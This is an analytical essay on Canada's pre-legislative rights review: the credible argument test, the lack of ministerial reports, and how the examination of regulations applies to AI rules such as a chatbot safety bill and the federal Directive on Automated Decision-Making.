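Under the Department of Justice's credible argument test, the Minister need not report a provision if a credible, good-faith argument that it is consistent with guaranteed rights could succeed in court. Edgar Schmidt wanted a more-likely-than-not test, under which the Minister would have to report any provision that is probably inconsistent.

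Both tests require a report on a provision that nobody can seriously defend, and neither requires one on a provision that will probably survive a court challenge. They differ when the government will probably lose but has a respectable case.

Judges have described a credible argument in slightly different ways. The Federal Court called it "valid and substantial" in one place and "realistic, sound, serious" in another. The Federal Court of Appeal described it as one, based on the current law, that "a court will accept". Taken literally, that would be stricter than Schmidt's test, because a Minister who expected to lose could not rely on such an argument. The appeal judges cannot have meant this, since they also held that the government may propose bills that are not likely to be constitutional.

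### How the department settled on its test

The department's Human Rights Law Section had to advise the Minister on examining bills as soon as it opened in 1982. After some debate, its lawyers adopted the "no reasonable argument" rule, under which the Minister reported a provision only if nobody could make a reasonable argument for its consistency. According to the Federal Court, they considered the wording of the law, how officials revise a bill as they draft it, and what a report by the Minister would mean. They also thought the examination could not be precise, so the standard had to depend on the quality of the arguments.

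The last reason was good in 1982, when there were no Charter judgments. It was weaker by 1993, when the department reviewed the rule and consulted all of its senior committees. They considered several alternatives, including the more-likely-than-not test, and decided to keep the existing rule under a new name, the credible argument test. The Federal Court found that the substance had not changed. It recorded that the committees thought the existing rule the most appropriate, but not why they rejected the more-likely-than-not test. The department reviewed its approach again in 2003 and updated it in 2005, 2006 and 2008, keeping the same threshold each time.

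The test is therefore the department's own interpretation of the law. Parliament never wrote it into a statute, and before Schmidt sued, no court had ruled on whether it was correct.

### Three clauses under the two tests

In this invented example, a government bill on online services has three contested clauses, and the lawyers agree on each clause's chance of surviving a court challenge.

| Clause | Chance of surviving | More-likely-than-not test | Credible argument test |
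|---|---|---|---|
| Services must remove violent threats within 24 hours | 70% | No report | No report |
| Users must prove their identity before posting | 35% | Report | No report, if the argument is a serious one |
| Inspectors may search homes without a warrant | 4% | Report | Probably a report, but it depends on the argument |

The choice of test matters most for the identity rule. The rule has a 65% chance of failing, so Schmidt's test requires a report. Under the department's test, the Minister need not report if there is a serious argument that the rule is a reasonable limit on free expression.

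The search power is harder to classify. Suppose the only argument for it is that the Supreme Court should abandon *Hunter v. Southam*, its 1984 ruling on search powers. If no judge has ever shown interest in doing that, the argument is hardly realistic, and the Minister should report. If several judges have just written a dissent in favour of doing it, the government's lawyers would have a serious argument, so the Minister might not report, even if the chance of winning were only 4% in both cases.

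This helps explain why the Federal Court refused to reason in percentages. The judge thought the odds of success were a poor guide to the quality of the legal analysis, and wrote that the assessment was "not akin to gambling probabilities". He also pointed out that the law changes, and that a dissent can become the majority view years later.

He was right that an argument's odds of success differ from its quality, but the test still depends partly on odds. An argument has to be capable of succeeding, and one whose chances are poor enough doesn't qualify. Schmidt alleged in his statement of claim that the department would accept arguments with a combined chance of success of 5% or less. The department denied using a fixed percentage, but its lawyers already estimated the odds of losing in court for their risk ratings.

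If the lawyers' odds are accurate and somebody challenges every clause, about 65 out of 100 clauses like the identity rule will fail in court. Under the credible argument test, the House could pass all 100 without getting any reports. Under the more-likely-than-not test, it would get 100 reports, about 35 of them on clauses that the courts later upheld. Which result is worse depends on how much harm a mistaken report does. I expect the harm to be mostly political, since a report does not stop a bill.

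## What the review has achieved since 1960

The public record contains one inconsistency report, which a Minister of Justice made under the Bill of Rights in 1975. It concerned a clause that the Senate, Parliament's appointed upper house, had added to a government bill. No Minister has reported a bill under section 4.1, the matching duty for the Charter. It is much harder to establish whether the review has improved bills in private, because the drafts and the legal advice on them are secret.

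### The Feeds Act, 1975

In 1975, the Minister of Justice reported to the House of Commons that a provision in a bill to amend the Feeds Act infringed the Bill of Rights. The Senate had added the provision, which presumed guilt, to the government's bill. After the report, it was removed. Driedger, the former Deputy Minister of Justice, described these events two years later and cited the page of the Commons debates for April 7, 1975, so there is little reason to doubt his account.

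The Federal Court wrote in 2016 that no government bill had ever triggered the duty to report. That fits Driedger's account if the court meant only clauses the government had proposed, because the offending clause came from a Senate amendment. Deputy Minister Pentney testified that amendments had only ever come close to an inconsistency, which is harder to reconcile with Driedger's account because the Senate's amendment evidently went further. Pentney may have meant only the years since the Charter.

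In 1975 the procedure worked as Parliament had intended. The Minister found a problem with a clause and reported it to the House, and the clause was dropped. But the Minister was criticising the Senate's work, which is much easier than criticising a bill that cabinet has approved.

The threshold for reporting may also have been lower then. When Driedger reviewed the older statutes, he called the burden-of-proof rules in drug cases "dubious" but did not count them as clear violations. If the Feeds Act clause was similar, somebody could probably have made a respectable argument for it, and the Minister might not have had to report it under the rule the department adopted in 1982.

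### The count up to 2026

On February 23, 2016, a Department of Justice official told a Commons committee that no Minister had ever made a report under section 4.1 (openparliament.ca, 2016). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) said the same in 2018, and the Department of Justice Canada repeated it in its 2024 evaluation of Charter Statements.

| Who counted | When | What the count covers | Reports |
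|---|---|---|---|
| Driedger | 1977 | Bill of Rights | 1 |
| Justice official | February 2016 | Charter | 0 |
| Federal Court | March 2016 | Government bills | 0 |
| CCLA | 2018 | Charter | 0 |
| Department of Justice Canada | 2024 | Charter | 0 |

These counts leave two small gaps. They do not rule out a Bill of Rights report on a private member's bill between 1977 and 1985, when Parliament took those bills out of the review. They also do not cover the period since 2024. Section 4.1 was still in force in the Government of Canada's June 2026 text of the Act. A written report under it would have been the first in the Charter's history and hard to miss, so the total is almost certainly still one.

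### Two explanations for the silence

The government's explanation is that its lawyers find the problems while a bill is still a draft and the sponsoring department fixes them, so nothing is left to report by the time the bill reaches the House. In Schmidt's case, the Attorney General argued that the duty works as a deterrent. As the CCLA summarised that theory, a Minister reports only as a last resort and then resigns, and the real vetting happens earlier.

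The critics' explanation is the threshold. The CCLA thought that a standard as low as the credible argument test could explain why there had been no reports. (The CCLA called the standard low and the Justice official called the threshold high, but they were describing the same rule. A bill needs little to pass, so a report needs a lot.)

The House would receive no reports whether lawyers removed every bad clause or left in dozens that would probably fail but had an arguable defence. Decades without a report therefore cannot help anyone choose between the two explanations.

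The official who testified in 2016 chose one explanation, "the high threshold for the report". That is a notable admission from inside the department, although it does not rule out prevention. About a week later, the Federal Court gave both explanations. It thought a report very unlikely because of the extent of the examination and the credible argument test.

Both are probably partly true. According to the court's account of the drafting process, when lawyers find an inconsistency, it is "either corrected or determined to fit within the scheme" of the credible argument test. A correction keeps the inconsistency out of the bill, but a clause that the lawyers judge to be arguable can go to the House unchanged. To judge the review, one would mainly need to know how often each happens, and the government has never published that.

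### Testimony that officials fix problems

The clearest evidence that the review has stopped bad drafts concerns regulations. John Turner, then Minister of Justice, testified in 1971 that the Deputy Minister sent a bad draft back with the message "we will not accept this, fix it up". The Deputy Minister brought any real dispute to Turner.

Turner was defending his own department, but a parliamentary committee had described the same practice and called the burden considerable. This suggests that officials were doing it fairly often.

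The department clearly found problems in those years, even though it did not report them. Officials preferred fixing a draft to making the report that section 3, read literally, then required. People subject to a bad regulation would presumably rather see it fixed than reported, but without reports, members of Parliament could not see which departments kept proposing bad ones.

The evidence from regulations applies only partly to bills. The Department of Justice could refuse to certify a regulation, and Driedger pointed out that a regulation cannot contain a declaration overriding the Bill of Rights. A department that wanted its regulation therefore had to accept Justice's objections. With a bill, the sponsoring department can take the dispute to cabinet, which can decide in the department's favour.

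Pentney was the main witness on the review of bills. The Federal Court wrote that the process "in practice, achieves its objectives", but it had no example of a clause that the process had changed. Its finding therefore describes how the system is supposed to run.

The judge presumed that cabinet surely does not set out to promote inconsistent laws, and that ministers will do their utmost to avoid conflict with the Minister of Justice. Those are reasonable guesses, but they would also be true of a cabinet that avoided conflict by persuading the Minister that its bill was arguable.

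Driedger offered more concrete examples, though from the start of the period. Before the Bill of Rights took effect, departments went through their own regulations and deleted or changed the provisions they thought contrary to it. Parliament amended the Fisheries Act's rules on seizure soon afterwards, and replaced the dubious rules on the burden of proof when it passed a new Narcotic Control Act. The two statutes, which anybody can check, are evidence that the Bill of Rights made the government correct existing law. That is an achievement, but the statutes do not show that the examination of new bills found any problems.

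Driedger also objected to judging the Bill of Rights by how many laws the courts had struck down. He compared this to calling the offences of piracy and treason useless because there had been no recent prosecutions. He argued that prevention happens before a bill becomes law, so court decisions cannot show it. He was right that a low count proves little. But his comparison is imperfect, because historians can find out whether there were any pirates, while nobody outside the government can find out how many bad clauses its drafts contained.

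In 2013 Rob Nicholson, then Minister of Justice, told the House that his government had never introduced legislation that he believed was inconsistent with the Charter or the Bill of Rights. He was answering another member's complaint that the government had breached the privileges of the House, in a statement reproduced by openparliament.ca. He also accepted that the duty to vet bills was his personally and that he owed it to the House. His assurance covers only what he believed, so a Minister who applies the credible argument test in good faith could give it about a bill that his own lawyers expected to fail in court.

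### Bills the department did not write

Prevention during drafting can only work on text that government lawyers draft, so a rough way to test the two explanations is to look at what happened to text drafted by others.

The Feeds Act clause came from the Senate, and the Minister reported it. This fits the prevention theory, because the clause had not been through the department's usual revisions. It also fits the idea that Ministers avoid embarrassing their own cabinet, so this one case does little to show which explanation is right.

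Private members' bills, which the review covered until 1985, are a better test of whether careful drafting explains the lack of reports on government bills. They did not get the same drafting, so if that explanation were right, the review should have produced some reports on them. Driedger counted none in the first seventeen years.

Perhaps no member introduced an inconsistent bill in all that time. That is hard to believe, though less so than it would be under the Charter, because courts then read the Bill of Rights narrowly. Perhaps Ministers set a high threshold from the beginning. Or they may not have bothered to report on bills that were going to fail anyway, since Driedger thought that only government bills had any real chance of becoming law. The last explanation seems the most likely, and it would mean that Ministers treated a mandatory duty ("shall report") as optional when a report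 would have made no practical difference.

### The Supreme Court tally

In Schmidt's case, the government cited court decisions as evidence that the credible argument test was working. It listed 34 cases between 2006 and August 2015 in which the Supreme Court of Canada had ruled on a rights challenge to federal law. The Court upheld the law in 22 (65%) and ruled against it in 12. The government argued that even in most of the cases it lost, judges had taken its arguments seriously, so the department had been right not to treat the laws as obviously inconsistent with rights.

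The Federal Court accepted this. It wrote that the results showed the test working over the last fifteen years, although the list covers less than ten. The judge's main point was that courts had not dismissed the arguments as frivolous.

The 12 failures are more informative than the overall percentage. For each one, the government recorded whether any Supreme Court judge had dissented from the finding of a violation, and whether any lower court judge had dissented or any lower court had reached a different result.

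| Case | What failed | Judicial support the government listed |
|---|---|---|
| *Smith* (2015) | Limits on medical marijuana | Dissent in the court of appeal |
| *Nur* (2015) | Mandatory minimum prison terms | Three Supreme Court judges; the trial court in part |
| *Federation of Law Societies* (2015) | Duties on lawyers to keep information about clients | None |
| *Carter* (2015) | Ban on physician-assisted death | Court of appeal |
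| *Mounted Police Association* (2015) | Exclusion of federal police from collective bargaining | One Supreme Court judge |
| *Whaling* (2014) | Delayed parole | None |
| *Bedford* (2013) | Prostitution offences | None |
| *St-Onge Lamoureux* (2012) | Presumptions in criminal trials | Two Supreme Court judges in part |
| *Tse* (2012) | Emergency wiretaps | None |
| *D.B.* (2008) | Burden of proof in youth justice | Four Supreme Court judges in part |
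| *Charkaoui* (2007) | Security certificates in immigration cases | Trial judge and court of appeal |
| *Hislop* (2007) | Limits on pensions for same-sex survivors | None |

Four of the 12 cases had a Supreme Court dissent, and four had support in the lower courts. The judgment gives the second figure as "25% (4 cases)", but four out of 12 is 33%. *Nur* is in both groups, so seven of the failed laws had some support from a judge and five had none. The government's count missed *Bedford*, where the Ontario Court of Appeal had upheld one of the offences. Including it leaves four laws for which the list shows no judge siding with the government.

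An argument may have been credible even if every judge rejected it. But the government's own test was whether judges had taken its arguments seriously, and it counted serious discussion in a majority judgment as well as support in a dissent. An argument could therefore pass even if the court explained at length why it was wrong, and it is hard to see how any argument that reached the Supreme Court could fail.

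The list also doesn't show how many of the 34 laws the department had examined, because it doesn't record when they were enacted or whether they were certified. Some of the laws predate the review, which began in 1960. The ban on assisted suicide in *Carter*, for example, goes back to the Criminal Code of 1892. Whether a court strikes down or upholds a law that old is not evidence of how well the review works.

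Other laws were recent enough for section 4.1 to apply. Parliament passed the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, at issue in *Charkaoui*, in 2001, and the Youth Criminal Justice Act, at issue in *D.B.*, in 2002. Both began as government bills, so section 4.1 covered them, but no Minister reported either one. Both had substantial support from judges, so the lack of a report is roughly what the credible argument test is supposed to produce.

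*Whaling* is the most awkward case for the department. The Abolition of Early Parole Act of 2011 delayed parole for some people who were already serving their sentences. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that this punished them a second time for the same offence, which section 11(h) of the Charter forbids. The government listed no dissent and no lower court ruling that upheld the delay. Charter law had only about three years to change between the department's examination and the ruling, and Nicholson was the Minister of Justice when Parliament passed the Act. The department may still have had a serious argument for the Act in 2011, but nobody outside the government can check.

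The law survived in 22 of the 34 cases, but two of these successes were companion appeals about provisions that another case on the list had already covered. Without those two, the law survived in 20 of 32 cases, or 63%. In three of the 22 successes, the court found that the law limited freedom of expression but that the limit was justified. Only one of the 34 cases, *Kazemi*, tested a law against the Bill of Rights, so the tally is almost entirely about the Charter and has little bearing on section 3.

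A bigger problem is that the tally covers only the Supreme Court, which mostly hears difficult or important cases. If a lower court struck down an indefensible law and the government did not appeal, the case would not be counted, even though such a law would show the review failing. Laws that nobody challenged are missing too. The tally also has no comparison group of unvetted laws, so a survival rate of 65% could reflect a good review or a useless one.

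### Why a government would not report itself

The Federal Court called a ministerial report "unlikely and perhaps unrealistic", and asked why a government would openly declare that its own bill violated the Charter or the Bill of Rights. The opposition would attack the report, anyone suing over the law would quote it, and the debate would probably force the government to reveal its legal defence in advance. The judge thought a government in that position might as well use the notwithstanding clause, which no federal government had done by 2016.

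The judge treated this as a reason to expect prevention, because a government that fears a report will correct any blatant inconsistency first. That is plausible, but a government can also avoid a report by finding a credible argument for leaving the clause alone.

If the government changes a clause, it gives up some of its policy, while finding an argument to defend it takes its lawyers some time. Ministers may be happy to take the lawyers' advice on a minor inspection power, but they have every reason to look for an argument when the clause carries out the central promise of an election campaign. If so, the review probably prevents the most harm in provisions that ministers care least about.

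A more serious worry is that a Minister might stay silent even when no credible argument supported the bill. That would be unlawful, and the evidence in Schmidt's case does not show that it has happened. But the court did not review any Minister's decision on a particular bill, and the House would have no way of knowing if a Minister had broken the law in this way.

### Evidence that would settle it

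Draft bills would be the most direct evidence of the review's effect. If researchers could compare early drafts, the rights advice given on them and the final text, they could count the clauses that changed because of that advice. A sample of old files would be enough. Cabinet confidentiality would not cover files more than twenty years old, but the legal advice would remain privileged unless the government released it.

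Researchers could do a better court study without any secret files. It would cover only provisions that the department had examined, include lower court rulings, and record how long each provision had been in force when it was struck down. If the review prevents bad laws, very few provisions should be struck down soon after taking effect without any judge siding with the government. If the threshold for reporting explains most of the lack of reports, such defeats should happen regularly. The study would still miss bad laws that nobody could afford to challenge.

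The department could also publish annual totals that reveal nothing about any particular bill. It could report how many measures reached the House after its lawyers had put their chance of losing in court above 70%, and how many measures officials had changed or dropped after "briefing up". A low first number and a high second one would support Pentney's account. A high first number would mean that the House had been voting on bills that the government's own lawyers expected to lose in court, without a report on any of them.

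## How regulations are examined, and which AI rules escape

Officials examine a draft regulation and raise any concerns privately with the body that wants to make it. The Minister of Justice usually has no duty to report on it to the House of Commons. A regulation also needs no public debate or vote, whereas a government bill gets both even if the Minister never reports on it.

Much of Canada's AI law could go through this process, because Bill C-34 leaves many of its chatbot rules to regulations. Other AI rules, such as regulators' guidelines and the government's policy on its own automated decisions, are not regulations, so nobody has to examine them this way.

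### Why the Minister's duty rarely applies

The Statutory Instruments Act requires officials to examine most draft regulations. The Minister does not have to examine those again under the Bill of Rights or the Charter, so the Minister's own duty covers only regulations not already examined under that Act.

Under Canada's Bill of Rights Examination Regulations, the Clerk of the Privy Council must send the Minister a copy of any unexamined regulation that arrives for registration, the step that formally records it. If the Minister reports an inconsistency to the House, the Clerk gets a copy of the report.

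It is a little odd that a department risks a public report if it skips the examination, but only a private warning if it submits its draft on time. There is a reasonable case for this, because it encourages departments to show lawyers their drafts while there is still time to change them.

Some regulations can skip both examinations. The 2013 version of the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Regulations* exempted a draft from examination if the finished regulation would not need registration. The Minister's duty begins only when a regulation is submitted for registration, so under that version neither the Clerk nor the Minister had to examine these regulations.

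### Four tests and a blue stamp

A body that wants to make a regulation sends the Clerk three copies of the draft in English and French. The Clerk and the Deputy Minister of Justice then check, as the Act requires, that the draft is legally authorized, does not use the power in an unusual way, respects rights and is properly drafted.

In practice, lawyers in the Department of Justice examine draft regulations. According to *Regulatory Process*, an older Privy Council Office guide, they stamp a draft if everything is in order (officials call this "blue-stamping") and return it to the sponsoring department, whose minister then signs it. A regulation needs less senior approval than a bill does. The Federal Court found that the drafter can certify a regulation without the approval of the Chief Legislative Counsel, though drafters do consult the Human Rights Law Section.

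A hypothetical regulation shows what each test adds. Suppose Parliament passes the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The bill lists harmful behaviours that chatbot companies must guard against, such as posing as a human or a doctor, or encouraging self-harm, and the Commission could add to the list by regulation. Suppose the Commission then drafts a regulation adding "trying to change a user's political opinions".

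The draft would probably pass the test of legal authority, because the bill lets the Commission specify "any other type of behaviour". It might still fail the test for unusual use of that authority. The behaviours already listed involve deception, manipulation or physical danger, and members who voted for the bill may not have expected the Commission to use it against political argument. The lawyers checking the drafting would want to know what counts as "trying" and whether the French version covers the same conduct.

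The rights test would raise the hardest questions. The regulation would restrict what companies' products can say and what users can hear. The lawyers would have to decide whether that is a reasonable limit on freedom of expression, and whether the regulation trespasses unduly on existing rights.

This test may be easier to pass than it sounds, because the Federal Court held that the credible argument test applies to regulations as well as bills. The Deputy Minister might therefore have no inconsistency to raise. But the Act seems to leave room for milder warnings, since the Clerk must point out "any matter" under the four tests that the Deputy Minister thinks deserves attention. A Deputy Minister could use that wording to tell the Commission that its draft was defensible but risky.

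### What a warning can do

The Statutory Instruments Act does not require the Commission to change its draft after a warning. The Clerk can refuse to register a regulation that nobody examined, but "shall register" one that was examined and failed, so a regulation can take effect even if the lawyers object to it.

The lawyers have more influence than this suggests, because a department normally needs the stamp before its regulation can go to cabinet. That requirement gave the Department of Justice the leverage that John Turner described in 1971. But the Commission would make its own regulations, and the bill does not require cabinet to approve them, so it might find a warning from the Department of Justice easier to ignore. It would still have good reason to listen, because it would have to defend the regulation in court.

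A regulation is not invalid merely because nobody examined it. If the Deputy Minister has determined that an unexamined document is a regulation, cabinet can revoke it on the recommendation of the Minister of Justice. Someone who thinks the regulation violates their rights can still challenge it on that ground.

### Public comment and the joint committee

Departments generally publish a draft regulation in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, before it is adopted. The public can then comment, usually for at least thirty days. The Statutory Instruments Act requires the finished regulation to be published within 23 days of registration, but it does not require departments to publish a draft or take comments.

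Publishing a draft gives civil liberties groups and companies a chance to raise problems that the lawyers missed or decided they could defend. On a technical subject like AI, these outsiders may well know more than the examiners about how a rule would work. But they do not see the lawyers' advice, so they cannot tell whether the government has already considered their objection.

After a regulation is made, the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, which has members from both the House and the Senate, can review it. The committee checks whether a regulation is lawful rather than whether it is good policy, and its criteria include conformity with the Charter and the Bill of Rights. It also asks whether a regulation makes people's rights depend too much on officials' discretion, and whether it deals with something that Parliament should have decided itself. That last criterion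 could matter a great deal for C-34, because the bill leaves so much to regulations.

Since 2003, the Statutory Instruments Act has given the committee a way to get regulations revoked, known as disallowance. It works in these steps:

1. The committee gives the body that made the regulation at least thirty days' notice.
2. It sends both Houses a resolution to revoke all or part of the regulation.
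3. Each House automatically adopts the resolution after fifteen sitting days, unless a minister files a motion against it. In that case the House debates the motion and votes.
4. If both Houses adopt the resolution, the body must revoke the regulation, normally within thirty days.

Disallowance is a stronger power than anything in section 3, because it can remove a rule without a lawsuit. It also requires the government to act if it wants to save the regulation. But a government with a majority in the House can usually win the vote, and the committee has rarely used the power. The committee mostly writes to departments asking them to fix the problem, which can take years while the regulation stays in force.

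Parliament is still most likely to learn of a rights problem in a regulation from the committee. But the committee has to find the problem itself, because the Clerk does not have to share any warnings with it.

### Which AI rules are regulations

The examination applies only to regulations. The definition covers documents made under a law-making power, documents backed by penalties, and any document that another federal statute calls a regulation. Guidance that companies are free to ignore would normally fall outside it.

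| AI rule | Is it a regulation? | Who examines it for rights | Who hears about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations under Bill C-34 | Yes | Clerk of the Privy Council and Deputy Minister of Justice | Cabinet or the Digital Safety Commission |
| Regulations under the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | They would have been | The same officials | Cabinet or the responsible minister |
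| Guidelines and codes under Bill C-34 | Probably not | The Commission, with advice on some from the Privacy Commissioner | The Commission |
| Technical standards that a regulation adopts | Only the regulation that adopts them | The Clerk and Deputy Minister, when they examine that regulation | The body making the regulation |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | No | No outside examiner for the directive; departments' lawyers advise on each system | The department using the system |

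If a body is unsure whether its document would be a regulation, it must ask the Deputy Minister of Justice, who decides. But a regulator that is confident its guideline is not a regulation has no duty to ask.

### Regulations under Bill C-34

Under the bill, cabinet would decide which chatbots the law covers. It could set the number of users above which a service has to comply, with different numbers for different types of chatbot. It could also apply the law to a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

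The Commission would write most of the detailed rules, and the bill lists at least 25 subjects for its regulations. For chatbots, these include:

- measures to reduce the risk of harmful content;
- measures for users who talk about suicide or violence;
- new types of harmful behaviour, and measures to prevent them;
- the information that companies must put in their digital safety plans.

The government's reason for this is that the Commission needs to be able to adjust companies' obligations as new risks appear and technology changes (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34 the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The argument is strong for AI rules, since a list of chatbot features that Parliament wrote in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two.

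Leaving safety measures to regulations makes the examination of the bill less informative. The bill requires a chatbot company to implement "any measures" that the regulations provide for. Lawyers cannot examine measures that nobody has written yet, so they can only ask whether the power to require them is consistent with rights. A power to require safety measures for users in crisis looks easy to defend, but a later regulation could make companies verify the identity of every user who mentioned violence. That would be much harder to defend, and the Minister's duty to report on the bill would be long over by then.

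Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, who supports AI regulation, welcomed the bill as a first step but thought its effectiveness would depend heavily on how the details were worked out, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). The bill's effect on rights also depends heavily on those details, which it leaves open.

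The bill adds two safeguards. One requires the Commission, when it makes regulations or guidelines, to take into account freedom of expression, equality, privacy, and the needs and perspectives of Indigenous peoples. This duty is useful because it applies while the Commission is still deciding what to do. But it is weaker than a ban on regulations that are inconsistent with rights, because a regulator can take a right into account and then decide that something else matters more.

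The Commission must also consult the Privacy Commissioner, the federal watchdog for personal information, before making certain regulations. If the Commission rejects a recommendation, it must tell the Privacy Commissioner why, but the clause does not require it to publish the reason. This is closer to real scrutiny than the Clerk's examination, because the Privacy Commissioner does not work for the Commission or the Department of Justice.

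The Commission must formally consult the Privacy Commissioner on regulations about design features for children and several kinds of age checks and restrictions, but not on regulations about measures aimed specifically at chatbots. It could therefore, without this consultation, make a regulation requiring chatbot companies to monitor conversations for signs of violence. The two bodies have a general duty to consult each other, but only as far as they consider appropriate.

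### The failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government's earlier attempt at a general AI law relied on regulations even more. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, but as introduced in 2022 it left cabinet to set the criteria for that category by regulation. The responsible minister could make other regulations, for example on the records companies had to keep.

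All of these would have gone through the Clerk's examination. But cabinet would have decided which systems were high-impact, so the House would have voted on the duties without knowing which systems they covered. An AI tool that screens job applicants raises very different rights questions from one that recommends films, and lawyers examining the bill could not have known whether the duties would apply to both.

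### Guidelines and codes of conduct

Bill C-34 lets the Commission issue guidelines, codes of conduct and similar documents. These documents are probably not regulations, because the bill has separate powers for regulations and does not present these documents as binding. The Clerk would therefore not have to examine them. The joint committee might still be able to review them, since it also covers some official documents that are not regulations, but it can disallow only regulations.

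In practice, guidance can work much like a rule. A chatbot company has to take "adequate" measures against harmful content. If the Commission uses its guidelines to judge what is adequate, ignoring them is a serious risk, and most companies will treat them as rules.

The bill requires the Commission to issue a guideline on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, about content suggesting that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. The guideline must also cover what information the company should hand over. For a chatbot, that could mean giving the police a private conversation.

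Such a guideline is useful because each company would otherwise decide for itself when to call the police, and some might report far too much or nothing at all. The Commission must also consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing it. But the guideline could affect privacy more than many of the regulations the Clerk would examine, such as one setting the deadline for submitting a safety plan.

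Rules that escape the examination are still subject to the Charter. In *Greater Vancouver Transportation Authority* (2009), the Supreme Court treated two transit bodies' advertising policies as binding rules and struck down the parts that banned political advertising on buses. A court could do the same with a guideline that worked as a rule, but only after the guideline had affected somebody who had found the money to sue.

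### Technical standards

AI rules often depend on technical standards, which set out how to test a system or measure its accuracy. A regulation can make a standard binding by referring to it, without copying its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Since 2015, the Statutory Instruments Act has expressly allowed a regulation to adopt a standard "as amended from time to time", so each new version becomes law automatically.

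The lawyers who examine the regulation can read the version of the standard current at the time. When the standards body revises the standard, nobody has to send the new version to the Clerk or publish it in the Canada Gazette. A private or international organisation can therefore change a Canadian legal duty without anyone in government checking the effect on rights.

This could matter for age estimation. Bill C-34 would require some services to estimate or verify users' ages, and a regulation might require their software to meet a particular standard. Suppose the standard were later revised to accept a higher error rate for some ethnic groups than for others. The software would wrongly block more adults from those groups, which raises an equality question that the original examination could not have covered.

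A regulator can avoid this by adopting only the version that exists on a fixed date. To use a newer version, it would have to amend its regulation, which would trigger another examination. But the law could then fall behind the technology, and for AI that could happen quickly. The Act already limits how far a regulator can refer to documents it wrote itself, because the regulator could otherwise avoid the examination by putting its rules in a separate document.

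### The government's own AI

The Treasury Board of Canada is a committee of cabinet. Its Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal institutions that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists examples of these decisions, such as whether somebody can enter Canada, qualify for a benefit or get a public service job.

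The Charter applies directly to these decisions because the government itself makes them. But the directive is an internal policy, not a regulation, so the Clerk does not have to examine it. The Treasury Board can also change it without the formal steps for a regulation. The Chief Information Officer announced one set of changes in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a message to senior officials.

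The directive instead requires departments to check each system. In the version that followed its third review, the senior official in charge of a program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into use. This is a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects, including on people's rights. The result puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Final decision | Who must approve the system |
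|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Can be automated | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Can be automated | No special approval |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human | Treasury Board |

From Level II up, the department must also either have an expert review the system and publish the review or a summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, it must test for unintended bias before launch and consult its lawyers "from the concept stage". It must update the assessment if it later makes significant changes, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

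In some ways this is better than the examination of bills and regulations. The department must publish the final results of the assessment, so anyone can see how it rated the system and question the rating. The certificate for a bill does not allow this. The directive also requires checks after a system is in use, which suits AI because a system can start producing unfair results when its data or the people it assesses change.

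However, the assessment measures how serious a decision's effects could be, not whether the system violates the Charter. The department's lawyers consider that question, but the directive does not require the department to publish their advice, and no one has to report a problem to the House. A department that breaks the directive answers to the Treasury Board, which can impose any consequence that the Financial Administration Act allows.

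The directive also does not apply to AI systems still in testing, or to agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. It does not cover private companies unless they supply a system that a federal institution uses.

The Treasury Board Secretariat was still revising the directive in late 2024, when it circulated *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so some details may have changed. The program that wants to use a system also fills in the questionnaire, and a lower score means fewer requirements, a weakness that would be hard to fix by editing the text. A team that honestly underestimates its system's impact could put it at Level II, where the software can make the final decision and neither the head of the department nor the Treasury Board has to approve the system.

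## Charter Statements and Canada's AI bills

Since December 2019, section 4.2 of the Department of Justice Act has required the Minister of Justice to table a Charter Statement for every government bill, a public document on how the bill could affect Charter rights. Members of Parliament do not see the legal advice on these bills. The statements on Bill C-27, which died in 2025, and Bill C-34, which is now before a committee, contain the government's most detailed public reasoning about AI legislation and rights.

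### What section 4.2 requires

Parliament added section 4.2 in December 2018 through a bill that mostly amended the Criminal Code, and the section took effect a year later. Jody Wilson-Raybould, then Minister of Justice, had already been tabling statements voluntarily on some bills. The new section made tabling them a legal duty, so a later Minister could not skip the statement on an awkward bill.

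The duty is light. A statement must set out a bill's potential effects on Charter rights, to inform Parliament and the public. The Minister does not have to conclude that the bill is consistent with the Charter, cite evidence or explain which alternatives the government rejected. The law also sets no deadline, as Geist (2026) pointed out in *The Missing Charter Statement*.

The department does more than this minimum, because it also argues that any limits on rights are justified. Sean Fraser, the Minister of Justice, tabled the statement on C-34 in the House of Commons on October 19, 2026. It begins with an explanatory note that limits it to effects that are "neither trivial nor too speculative". The note also describes the statement as not comprehensive and "not a legal opinion on the constitutionality of a bill".

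Leaving out speculative effects is sensible for most bills, but it is a problem for AI bills because their most serious effects may depend on unwritten regulations and unreleased products.

| | Inconsistency report | Charter Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which bills | Only those the Minister finds inconsistent | Every government bill |
| Which rights | Bill of Rights or Charter | Charter only |
| Required content | The inconsistent provisions | Potential effects on rights |
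| Finding | Inconsistent | None required |
| Timing | First convenient opportunity | No deadline |

In 1960, Davie Fulton expected members of Parliament to get an opinion on every government bill. Charter Statements are the closest thing to this in the law, but they don't have to give the yes or no that Fulton had in mind.

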